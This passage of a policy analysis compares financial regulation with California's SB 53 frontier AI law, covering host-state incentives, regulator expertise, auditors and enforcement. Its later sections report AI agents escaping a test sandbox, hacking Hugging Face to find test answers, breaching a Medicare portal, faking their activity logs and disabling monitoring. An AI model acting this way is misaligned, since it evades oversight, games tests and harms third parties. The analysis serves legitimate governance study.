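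London is a less clear case of spillover than Iceland because British taxpayers bore much of the harm. Their government had to put £45.5 billion into the Royal Bank of Scotland. Officials had seen competitiveness as a clear and immediate benefit and had not believed in the danger. When Parliament replaced the FSA after the crisis, it dropped the agency's duty to consider competitiveness. In 2023 it gave the FSA's successors a secondary objective of promoting competitiveness and growth.

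### Switzerland: one bank too large for its host

In March 2023 Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, collapsed, and the Swiss government arranged for its larger rival UBS to take it over. Switzerland now has only one global bank, whose assets exceed the country's annual economic output. If UBS failed, no other Swiss bank would be large enough to rescue it.

The government responded with a plan to make UBS fund its foreign subsidiaries entirely with core capital, which is mainly shareholders' money. Suppose a subsidiary is worth $10 billion and UBS has paid for it with $4 billion of core capital and $6 billion of debt. If the subsidiary loses half its value, the $5 billion loss uses up the core capital and leaves the parent bank in Switzerland $1 billion short. If UBS had funded the whole $10 billion with core capital, the parent could absorb the loss.

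UBS lobbied for a softer rule. Two days before the first vote, its chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, said it would be "bearable" if the bank could meet part of the requirement with AT1 bonds, a type of debt that a bank can write off in a crisis (Swissinfo's *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote* (2026)). On September 23, 2026, the Council of States, the upper house of parliament, voted 29 to 16 to require 90% core capital (trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026)). That was slightly less than the 100% the government wanted, but UBS estimated it would still need about $16 billion more capital (EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries* (2026)).

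A committee of the lower house, the National Council, backed the 90% rule on November 24 by 13 votes to 12 (Colliander's *Bakslag för UBS* (2026)). UBS shares fell only slightly (*Lex UBS* (2026)). The Swiss bankers' association urged the full chamber to reject the rule, warning of damage well beyond UBS and the financial industry (finews.ch's *Bankiervereinigung* (2026)). The chamber had not yet voted.

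After the September vote, people publicly debated whether UBS would leave. Foy (2026), in *‘Switzerland has spoken’. Will UBS leave?*, described a range of responses, from keeping billions of dollars of extra capital to shrinking the bank's international business. A smaller foreign business would cost Switzerland some tax but would also reduce the risk that had worried parliament. The business magazine Bilanz, in *Diese Folgen hat der UBS-Entscheid für die Schweiz* (2026), credited the upper house with defying the bank's lobbying but thought the decision endangered Switzerland's competitiveness.

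A host can evidently be strict with a firm it badly wants to keep. But the Swiss were protecting their own money, because they would have to pay for a rescue of UBS, and they had seen Credit Suisse fail three years earlier. The dispute is poor evidence that a host would be as strict to protect foreigners. The rule passed the committee by a single vote even though the Swiss had so much at stake.

### New York: strict with somebody else's bank

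On August 6, 2012, New York's Department of Financial Services accused Standard Chartered, a London-based bank, of hiding about $250 billion of transactions for Iranian clients from American regulators. Federal agencies had been investigating the same conduct, but the department, which was less than a year old, did not wait for them. Its head, Benjamin Lawsky, threatened to revoke the bank's licence to operate in New York, which the bank needed to process payments in dollars.

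Standard Chartered replied that transactions worth less than $14 million had broken the rules. Its shares fell by about 16% in a day. Eight days after the accusation, the bank settled with the state for $340 million. The federal agencies took until December to reach their settlement, for another $327 million.

But New York risked very little. Standard Chartered had its headquarters and most of its business elsewhere, and it could not leave New York without losing its direct access to dollars. The state received the penalty, while the bank's shareholders were mostly abroad. British politicians complained that New York was attacking a competitor of New York's own banks. In the terms used here, New York was mainly a market jurisdiction for Standard Chartered, although it hosts many other banks.

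The case therefore suggests that overlapping powers can help, because a regulator with little to lose may act when another hesitates. It doesn't show that a hub will be strict with the firms it depends on. If California hesitated to act against an AI developer based there, New York or Illinois could step in, and California could do the same with a developer that moved its staff to Texas.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

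In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates the access to June 18 and OpenAI's notice to the responsible agency to September 10, 84 days later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its model reached individual patients' records.

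Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's Sam Altman about the late notice. Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI to*). Australia was responsible for some of the later delay. The public learned of the breach about two weeks after the agency did, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

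The direct damage seems to have been minor, but the incident is a nearly pure spillover. The company and its staff were in California and paid taxes there, while the victim was a government in Australia. If no Californian lost anything, s is zero, and no amount of harm to Australia would make enforcement worthwhile for a state that counted only its residents' losses. Californian law also gave Australia no right to be told about the breach. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office and allows the state to pass these reports to the federal government, but it does not mention foreign governments.

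California did sue OpenAI in November, after the company's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, which is based in New York. So the state sometimes acts when the direct victim is elsewhere. Reputation may explain this, because the attacks were widely known by then and many Californians were alarmed. Information Age reported in November that Australia had begun to consider stricter rules of its own.

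### Would a catastrophe strike the host too?

One reply to the spillover argument is that the worst harms from AI would not stay abroad. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody could control would threaten Californians as much as anyone else, so a selfish host would still want to prevent it.

The table applies the condition for enforcement as a rough test, assuming that harm would be spread evenly across the world's population and that the expected loss from exit is $100 million.

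| Who decides | Share of the harm to its own residents | Avoided harm needed to justify enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | 0.5% | $20 billion |
| United States | 4% | $2.5 billion |
| A government that counted everyone | 100% | $100 million |

The reply holds for the most extreme risks. Suppose a life is worth $10 million, roughly the value American agencies use when weighing the costs of safety rules. A rule that reduced the chance of a disaster killing all 39 million Californians by one in a million would be worth about $390 million to the state. That is well above the expected loss from exit, even without counting lives outside California.

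The reply is much weaker for harms between $100 million and $20 billion, which would be worth preventing for the world but not for California. The gap may be narrower than the table suggests, because financial damage tends to be greater where there is more wealth, and California produces between 3% and 4% of the world's output. If it bore that share of the damage, the state would act on harms above roughly $3 billion. But harm can be concentrated abroad. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 began in Ukraine and did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, according to a White House estimate. If 0.5% of the damage from a similar attack fell on California, preventing it would be worth $50 million to the state, half the expected loss from exit.

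The threshold also rises with the severity of the remedy. If banning a model were certain to drive away a developer worth $5 billion to California, the ban would have to prevent more than $1 trillion of evenly spread harm for the state to gain.

Officials also have to believe the danger is real, and London's regulators did not. Switzerland became stricter after Credit Suisse collapsed, when the danger was obvious. A host that needs a similar warning about AI might get it from a minor incident, such as the Medicare breach, or from a disaster.

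### How bank supervisors share information

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed in 1975 on how to divide responsibility for supervising international banks, and revised the agreement in 1983. Supervisors in different countries now sign agreements to exchange information regularly and keep it confidential (*Online Appendix for "The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision"*). Many large banks also have a "college" of supervisors from their main countries, who meet to discuss the bank.

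Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2022), in *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*, studied agreements signed by 93 countries and found that cooperation between supervisors generally made banks more stable. The benefit was greater when supervisors were stricter and had better information. It was smaller for larger international banks, which is a serious weakness because the largest banks pose the most risk (VoxEU).

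Banks also exploit gaps in cooperation between supervisors. *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage* (Beck, Silva and Wagner, 2025), a study of 268 agreements, found that banking groups moved lending and risk into subsidiaries in countries that the agreements did not cover. This distorted a country's foreign lending by 21% on average.

Cooperation is weakest when a bank is failing and each government wants to limit its own losses. In 2008 the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg authorities first tried to rescue the bank Fortis together, then split it along national lines. The split fits a remark that Beck and colleagues attribute to Charles Goodhart and Mervyn King, that banks are "international in life and national in death". The euro countries later went beyond sharing information. Since 2014 the European Central Bank has directly supervised their largest banks, so the supervisor now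 answers for a much larger share of the people who would be harmed. For such systems, Agarwal and colleagues also suggested setting conditions in advance under which a more distant regulator can step in, especially in bad times and with large banks.

AI has nothing as developed. The nearest equivalent is a network of government AI institutes that work on shared methods for testing models. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union and Australia, formed it in 2024. Most of the institutes have no power to regulate a developer, and membership does not oblige them to tell each other about incidents. Australia heard about the Medicare breach from OpenAI itself.

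Copying the banking model would be difficult. A foreign bank usually needs permission to open in a country, so the supervisor there can withhold permission if it doesn't get the information it needs. An AI developer can reach users in that country from California without a local office or licence. Bank supervisors also have a reason to share information with each other, since many countries both send banks abroad and host foreign ones. Australia, for example, hosts no frontier AI developer, so it has little information to offer California in return.

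A modest version would still have helped in this case. Host governments could require developers to notify any government whose systems their models had entered, within the same deadline that applies at home. SB 53's usual deadline is 15 days, and Australia waited 84 days. The host would risk very little, because a developer has little reason to leave over sending one more copy of a report it already has to write.

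## Expertise: whether regulators near the industry know more

A host government that undervalues harm abroad could still regulate better than a distant one if it understands the industry much better. It can hire from the same labour market as the firms, and its officials can easily meet engineers, founders and former employees. A host with many firms also has enough work to justify a specialist agency or court.

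Some evidence from finance suggests that nearness helps. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after a federal bank regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail than similar banks in the same area. Kedia and Rajgopal (2011) found that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, was more likely to investigate companies near its offices, and that those companies were less likely to misreport their accounts.

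In both studies the nearby officials worked for a national agency, so their budgets did not depend on the local economy. State bank examiners also work close to the banks, yet Agarwal and colleagues found them more lenient than federal examiners. Being nearby therefore seems to help regulators notice problems, but they may do less about them if their government depends on the local firms. California's officials, like the state examiners, are close to the firms and work for a government that depends on them.

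### What specialisation gives Delaware's judges

Delaware's Court of Chancery is the best-known specialist body that a host has built around an industry. It dates from 1792, had seven judges in 2025, and decides cases without juries. Most of its judges practised business law in the state before joining the court. The governor nominates them for 12-year terms and the state senate confirms them.

Specialisation makes the Delaware Court of Chancery fast and fairly predictable. A judge who has seen dozens of merger disputes can tell an ordinary contract term from a strange one, and the court's written opinions help lawyers predict how it will rule. When Elon Musk tried to abandon his $44 billion purchase of Twitter, the company sued him there on July 12, 2022. The court set a trial for October, and Musk completed the purchase that month without a trial.

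But the judges' knowledge of business law is only part of the reason the court works. Each side can demand the other's documents and has every reason to expose the other's weak arguments. Long terms also give judges some protection when they rule against a powerful person, as McCormick did over Musk's pay. People often use the word "expertise" for three separate things:

- technical knowledge, which for AI means understanding how developers train and test models
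- access to a firm's private information, such as test results for a model it has not released
- independence, or the freedom to reach an unwelcome conclusion without risking one's income or career

An engineer at OpenAI has technical knowledge and access but little independence, while a university researcher may have knowledge and independence but see only what the company publishes.

Access to companies matters more in AI than it did in climate science. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes showed in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023) that Exxon's own scientists forecast global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly cast doubt on it for years. Scientists elsewhere reached the same conclusions without Exxon's help because anyone can measure the atmosphere. But outsiders can test an AI developer's unreleased model only if the developer allows it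 or the law requires it.

Being near the industry mainly helps a government gain technical knowledge, because it makes hiring experts easier. Access to the firms' information depends more on legal powers such as subpoenas and reporting duties. Being nearby may even make regulators less independent, since officials may hope to work for the firms next.

Delaware's model also suits company law better than AI. A judge's knowledge of directors' duties stays useful for decades, whereas knowledge of how to test AI models can go out of date within a year or two. The court regularly hears similar disputes, while a frontier AI regulator oversees only a few companies and may rarely see a serious case.

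### Why an interested expert's advice loses value

A regulator without enough staff will probably ask developers for advice. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed how useful such advice is in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their standard example, an expert knows a number t, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A decision-maker who does not know t hears the expert's message and then chooses an action. The decision-maker wants the action to equal t, but the expert wants it to equal t + b, where b is the expert's bias. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one they wanted.

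Suppose t is how leniently a state should treat a new AI model, from 0 for a very dangerous model to 1 for a harmless one. The developer knows t and wants treatment more lenient by b. If the state believed exact reports, the developer would report t + b. The state would expect this and discount the report, so the developer would exaggerate further, until the state could learn nothing from exact reports.

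Vaguer messages can survive. The developer can divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and reveal only which one contains t. The state can believe this if a developer on the boundary between two intervals gains nothing by choosing one message over the other. For that to hold, each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4b. If the shortest has length L and there are N intervals, their lengths must add up to 1:

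N × L + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since L has to be positive, N messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the state can believe at most three messages. With b = 0.2, it is 0.8 for two messages and 2.4 for three, so the limit is two. With b = 0.3, it is 1.2 for two messages, so the developer has only one message. It would send that message whatever the truth was, so the state learns nothing.

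| Bias b | Messages the state can believe | What each message tells the state about t | Reduction in the state's average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, or 0.47 to 1 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 to 0.1, or 0.1 to 1 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 to 1 | None |

In this model, a state should take a developer's warning that an AI system is dangerous seriously, but it learns little from a claim that the system is safe. When b is 0.2, the warning places t in the bottom tenth of its range, while the claim of safety rules out only that tenth.

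The model also supports part of the case for hosts. The bias b is the gap between what the developer wants and what the government wants. California wants developers to prosper, so the gap is probably smaller for California than for a government that cares only about safety, and developers can be franker with it. But California would use what it learned to pursue its own aims, which give little weight to people abroad.

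Wouter Dessein showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that letting an expert decide works better than asking for advice if the expert's bias is small enough. In the example, letting the developer decide gives the state an average squared error of b². When b is 0.05, that error is 0.0025, compared with about 0.016 when the state takes advice and then decides. When b is 0.3, it is 0.09, slightly worse than the 0.083 the state would get by deciding with no information. This is a serious argument for letting developers write their own safety frameworks, as SB 53 does, but only if their aims are close to the public's. Nobody has measured b for an AI developer, and it probably grows when a delayed release would cost billions of dollars.

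The example assumes that false claims carry no penalty and that nobody can check them. Penalties for false statements, or tests that the regulator can repeat, would make a developer's claims more believable. A second expert with the opposite bias can also help, as opposing parties do in the Court of Chancery. A safety group or a competitor could fill that role for AI, but neither would normally see the developer's private test results.

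### Officials who later work for the industry

Regulators that hire from the industry's labour market also lose staff to it, and the evidence is mixed on whether this makes officials lenient.

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used published CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. They found that moves in both directions between regulators and private firms were more common when enforcement was intense. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, we would expect more of them to move to private firms when enforcement was light. Lucca and colleagues thought the pattern fitted the explanation that strict and complicated rules make people who understand them valuable to banks. If so, regulators would be tempted to make rules too complicated.

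They also found that more regulators left for private jobs during booms, and that regulators were staying in government for less time, especially the better educated. This may be a bigger problem than favouritism for an AI regulator in 2026, because the industry is booming and a small office could lose its only specialist.

DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Those who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC had generally been tougher than their colleagues, recovering a larger share of investors' losses and naming the chief executive as a defendant more often. This is probably because lawyers can impress future employers by winning. In Washington, D.C., however, the study found some signs of leniency.

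As critics of the revolving door would predict, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them.

One explanation for the difference is that an SEC lawyer shows skill publicly in court, whereas an examiner's generosity is visible mainly to the applicant. AI oversight involves both kinds of work. A state lawyer suing OpenAI has reason to be tough, but an official who decides privately that an incident needs no follow-up could please a developer without anyone else noticing. Publishing the reasons for such decisions, with confidential details removed, would reduce the temptation to do this.

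### Staff, money and pay in late 2026

If nearness alone produced expertise, California would have the strongest AI oversight body in the world. It has one of the smallest.

| Body | Staff and budget | How it gets developers' private information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Two positions and $618,000 a year proposed for SB 53, plus an outside adviser | Legally required incident reports and summaries of risk assessments |
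| California Department of Justice | Eight positions and $2.2 million proposed for SB 53 | Subpoenas and lawsuits |
| California Department of Technology | An outside adviser | No power under SB 53 to demand it |
| New York's AI office, in the Department of Financial Services | Duties begin in 2027 | Legally required filings |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, under an earlier name | Voluntary agreements |
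| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, as of 2025 | Voluntary agreements |

The California figures come from the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), which describes the governor's proposed budget for 2026–27. Cal OES has 1,914 positions and mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The same proposal gave it three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations, slightly more than it gave for SB 53. A separate law on AI and cybersecurity brought it another two positions and $717,000 to write a playbook. The two SB 53 positions were for setting up channels for reports from developers and the public, not for testing models. The legislature's estimate of SB 53's cost had not included Cal OES because of late amendments to the bill.

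The state has partly filled the gap with outside experts. The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit that the legislature created, employs two AI science advisers and places them in state agencies. Both started in June 2026, according to Friedrich (2026), *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety*. Michael Chen, the adviser at Cal OES, came from METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI agents, where he helped review a developer's assessment of the risk of sabotage by its agents. Justin Norman advises the Department of Technology. Under SB 53, the department must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier developer". Its first report is due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

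Chen's appointment is some evidence that being near the industry helps, since the state found a specialist in its own labour market. But an adviser who can read a developer's report and ask hard questions may still lack the staff or computers to repeat its tests. CCST's *AI Science Advisor to the California Governor’s Office of Emergency Services* (2026) offered $190,000 to $220,000 a year, with more for exceptional candidates, and asked for a commitment of at least one year. It listed experience of developing frontier models as a preferred qualification. Anthropic's advertisements for researchers in 2025 commonly offered more than $300,000, excluding shares, so anyone with that experience would probably have to take a large pay cut.

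National bodies have similar trouble with pay. In 2025 most career federal salaries in the United States could not exceed about $195,000, and the UK institute advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000. The institute has still recruited well. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Britain hosts far fewer frontier developers than California, yet its institute's budget is about 30 times what California proposed to spend on SB 53 across two agencies. London's supply of AI researchers surely helped the institute hire, but the government also had to choose to pay them. The comparison is a little unfair to California, because a national government has more money and the institute does research for many purposes besides checking compliance with a law.

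The British institute can test a model well but needs the developer's consent to see it before release. Developers have a legal duty to report to Cal OES, but the agency has few people who could tell whether a report is complete. New York's office could eventually have both legal powers and staff, and it belongs to the department that pursued Standard Chartered in 2012.

### "Trust but verify"

California's official answer to its shortage of expertise is to draw on the industry's expertise and then check companies' safety claims. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academic leaders for advice. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), called this approach "trust but verify". It recommended strong independent checks, including outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system. It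 also acknowledged that AI evaluation was not yet a rigorous science, which makes verification hard even for a well-staffed regulator.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains how SB 53 follows this approach. Developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. The report defends this as a response to an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that mainly produces information should help officials write better rules later.

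In Crawford and Sobel's terms, verification keeps a developer's reports from being cheap talk, so the value of the approach depends on how much the state verifies. So far California has relied more on trust than on verification. A California Assembly committee analysis notes that SB 53 sets no particular standards for disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The legislature also dropped the outside audits that an earlier version required. The Carnegie report concludes that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents.

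The Carnegie report's list of contributors shows how small the pool of experts is. Of the report's 13 writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar now works for Anthropic and Michael Chen for Cal OES. Cuéllar also co-led the 2025 California report with two others. Dean Ball, one of five outside advisers, has joined OpenAI. According to the report, all three finished their work on it before changing jobs.

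These moves don't show that anyone slanted their advice, and the report called for stronger verification, which a developer would be unlikely to want. Chen's move probably helps the state, since he now advises an agency on carrying out a law he has studied closely. But a state will find very few advisers who understand how frontier models work and have no past or likely future in the industry. It could at least ask advisers to disclose job talks with developers and keep them out of decisions about a prospective employer.

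### Outside auditors

A state can also rely on private firms, which can pay specialists more than an agency can. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which lets California approve "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

Neither law requires developers to be audited, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. The criteria for approving verification organisations are due in May 2027, and the register starts in 2029. A developer that volunteers for an audit gets a modest benefit, because if someone later sues over harm, a court can treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive. Careful developers are more likely to volunteer than careless ones, so voluntary audits may cover the firms that least need them.

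The main risk with private auditors is that they depend on the companies they examine. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested the effect of reducing this dependence in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the normal system, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

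The researchers and the state's regulator chose a random group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. They later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less. Because several things changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the rechecks.

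The experiment also depended on being able to measure the true pollution level. A second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but two competent teams may disagree about whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon. Rechecking an AI audit would therefore cost more and be less conclusive.

An auditor that developers don't pay is still not fully independent if they control its access. METR does not charge developers for its evaluations, but it can usually examine an unreleased model only if the developer lets it in. An evaluator may worry that if it publishes an embarrassing finding, the developer won't let it in again. One proposal that California considered in September 2026 would have addressed this by placing independent specialists inside frontier companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive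 order* (2026). They would see much more, but they might come to share the assumptions of the people they worked with every day.

### Licensed private regulators

A more ambitious proposal would give private firms much of the regulator's job. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, while industry standards leave decisions about public values to people whom voters cannot remove. The government would instead set target outcomes, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, then license private regulators and audit their results. Companies would have to buy one of these regulators' services, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to meet the targets.

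A private regulator could hold licences in many countries, which might help with harm to people outside the jurisdiction that hosts the firms. Australia, for example, could license a regulator that already examined OpenAI for California, and would get information it now has to wait for.

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, companies choose and pay their regulator, so a lenient one may attract more customers. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to remove the licence of any regulator that misses its targets. This could work for fraud, because officials can count fraudulent transactions, but it would work much less well for a catastrophe that might happen once in 50 years. A careless regulator could meet a target of no disasters for decades by luck, so officials would have to judge its methods instead of its results. They would then need much of the technical knowledge that the system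 was supposed to let them do without.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary version in which a developer that met a private body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. This protection is a much larger reward than SB 813 offers and would attract more developers. It would also remove one of the few remedies available to people outside the host jurisdiction, so a lax private body would do more damage than a lax auditor. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among these bodies, but a developer unhappy with strict standards could still leave the system.

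Supporters of both proposals have some stake in the outcome. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer of any private regulator, and Ball has since joined OpenAI. Gillian Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised California on its next steps in autumn 2026. Hadfield and Clark first published their idea in 2019, when the industry was far smaller, so it would be unfair to treat it as a response to the current pressure for regulation.

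California's recommendations of November 2026 go further than the laws it has passed. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes proposals for the state to set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Mandatory testing would reach the developers that a voluntary system misses. To avoid Gujarat's original problem, the state could assign the testers itself and charge developers a fee, as Nevada charges casino applicants for their own investigations. It would also need enough specialists of its own to recheck a sample of the testers' work, and two positions at Cal OES would not be enough. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

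## Enforcement: California's frontier AI law in its first year

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, had been in force for six months when OpenAI lost control of models it was testing and they broke into another company's systems. State officials concluded that the law did not oblige OpenAI to report the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta still sued OpenAI in November, under two older, more general laws.

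### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can exceed the threshold by continuing to train an older model. Stricter duties apply to a large frontier developer, whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory with a rich parent company can therefore qualify as large.

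The table sets out the main duties. Cal OES is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

| Duty | Which frontier developers | When | Who sees the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large | Review every year; publish major changes within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All, but only large ones have to summarise their risk assessments | By the day of release | The public |
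| Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Report critical safety incidents | All | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Report incidents that put lives in imminent danger | All | Within 24 hours of discovery | The police or another suitable authority |
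| Run an anonymous channel for safety staff's concerns | Large | Monthly updates to the employee | Officers and directors, every quarter |

In its framework, a large developer has to describe how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does if so, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It also has to cover the risk that a model it uses internally will get around the developer's oversight. The developer decides what to promise in the framework, but breaking those promises violates the law.

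These rules concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

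Transparency reports are due only when a developer makes a model available to others. A model still being tested needs no report, even if it is more capable than any model on the market.

An incident report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary that leaves out the companies' names.

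Under SB 53's whistleblower section, covered safety staff can report a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to address it. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can also issue a temporary order against retaliation, which stays in force during an appeal.

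SB 53 does not protect employees for sharing concerns with outside evaluators. That could matter in disputes like the one at OpenAI, which fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press. The three dispute the company's account, and one reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. An employee fired for talking to METR would have a weak claim under SB 53, but a stronger one if they had also warned a manager.

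Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks the disclosure, reporting or framework rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they fail to do so. The legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to meet opponents' objections, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

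SB 53 has none of the outside audits, shutdown requirements or limits on release that the vetoed SB 1047 contained. It also does not require a developer to report an incident to its victim or the public. Cal OES can receive reports, but the law gives the office no power to demand further documents.

### Why the attack on Hugging Face was probably not reportable

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models got out of a closed test of their hacking ability, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where developers share models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test. According to the state's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets. It announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed on July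 21 that its models were responsible.

SB 53 requires developers to report four categories of "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded that the attack arguably fell into none of them.

| Type of incident | What makes it reportable | The attack on Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone steals or tampers with a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves | Death or bodily injury | No injuries |
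| A catastrophic risk comes true | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage | Limited damage and no injuries |
| A developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Deception outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Disputed |

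The first three types require actual harm on a scale the attack did not reach. Arnold and Llerena point out that a government would usually know about such harm without a report.

Deception is the only type that might apply, and it has three conditions. The first is that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, so the models might simply have used every available means to finish their task. The evidence is now stronger. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated with OpenAI's permission and reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

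The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skill, so Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably meets this condition. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, treats the law as excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better.

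Their strongest doubt concerns the last condition, that the incident show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes some disaster slightly more likely, and a break-in with limited damage falls far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses. A reasonable counterargument is that the law's definition of catastrophic risk names unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control, and the models did both, though not on the scale the definition requires. A court could accept that argument, but a developer deciding whether to report would have good grounds to reject it.

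A later episode comes closer to the definition. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable its own monitoring. Someone would still have to establish that the agents had used deception and that catastrophic risk had increased.

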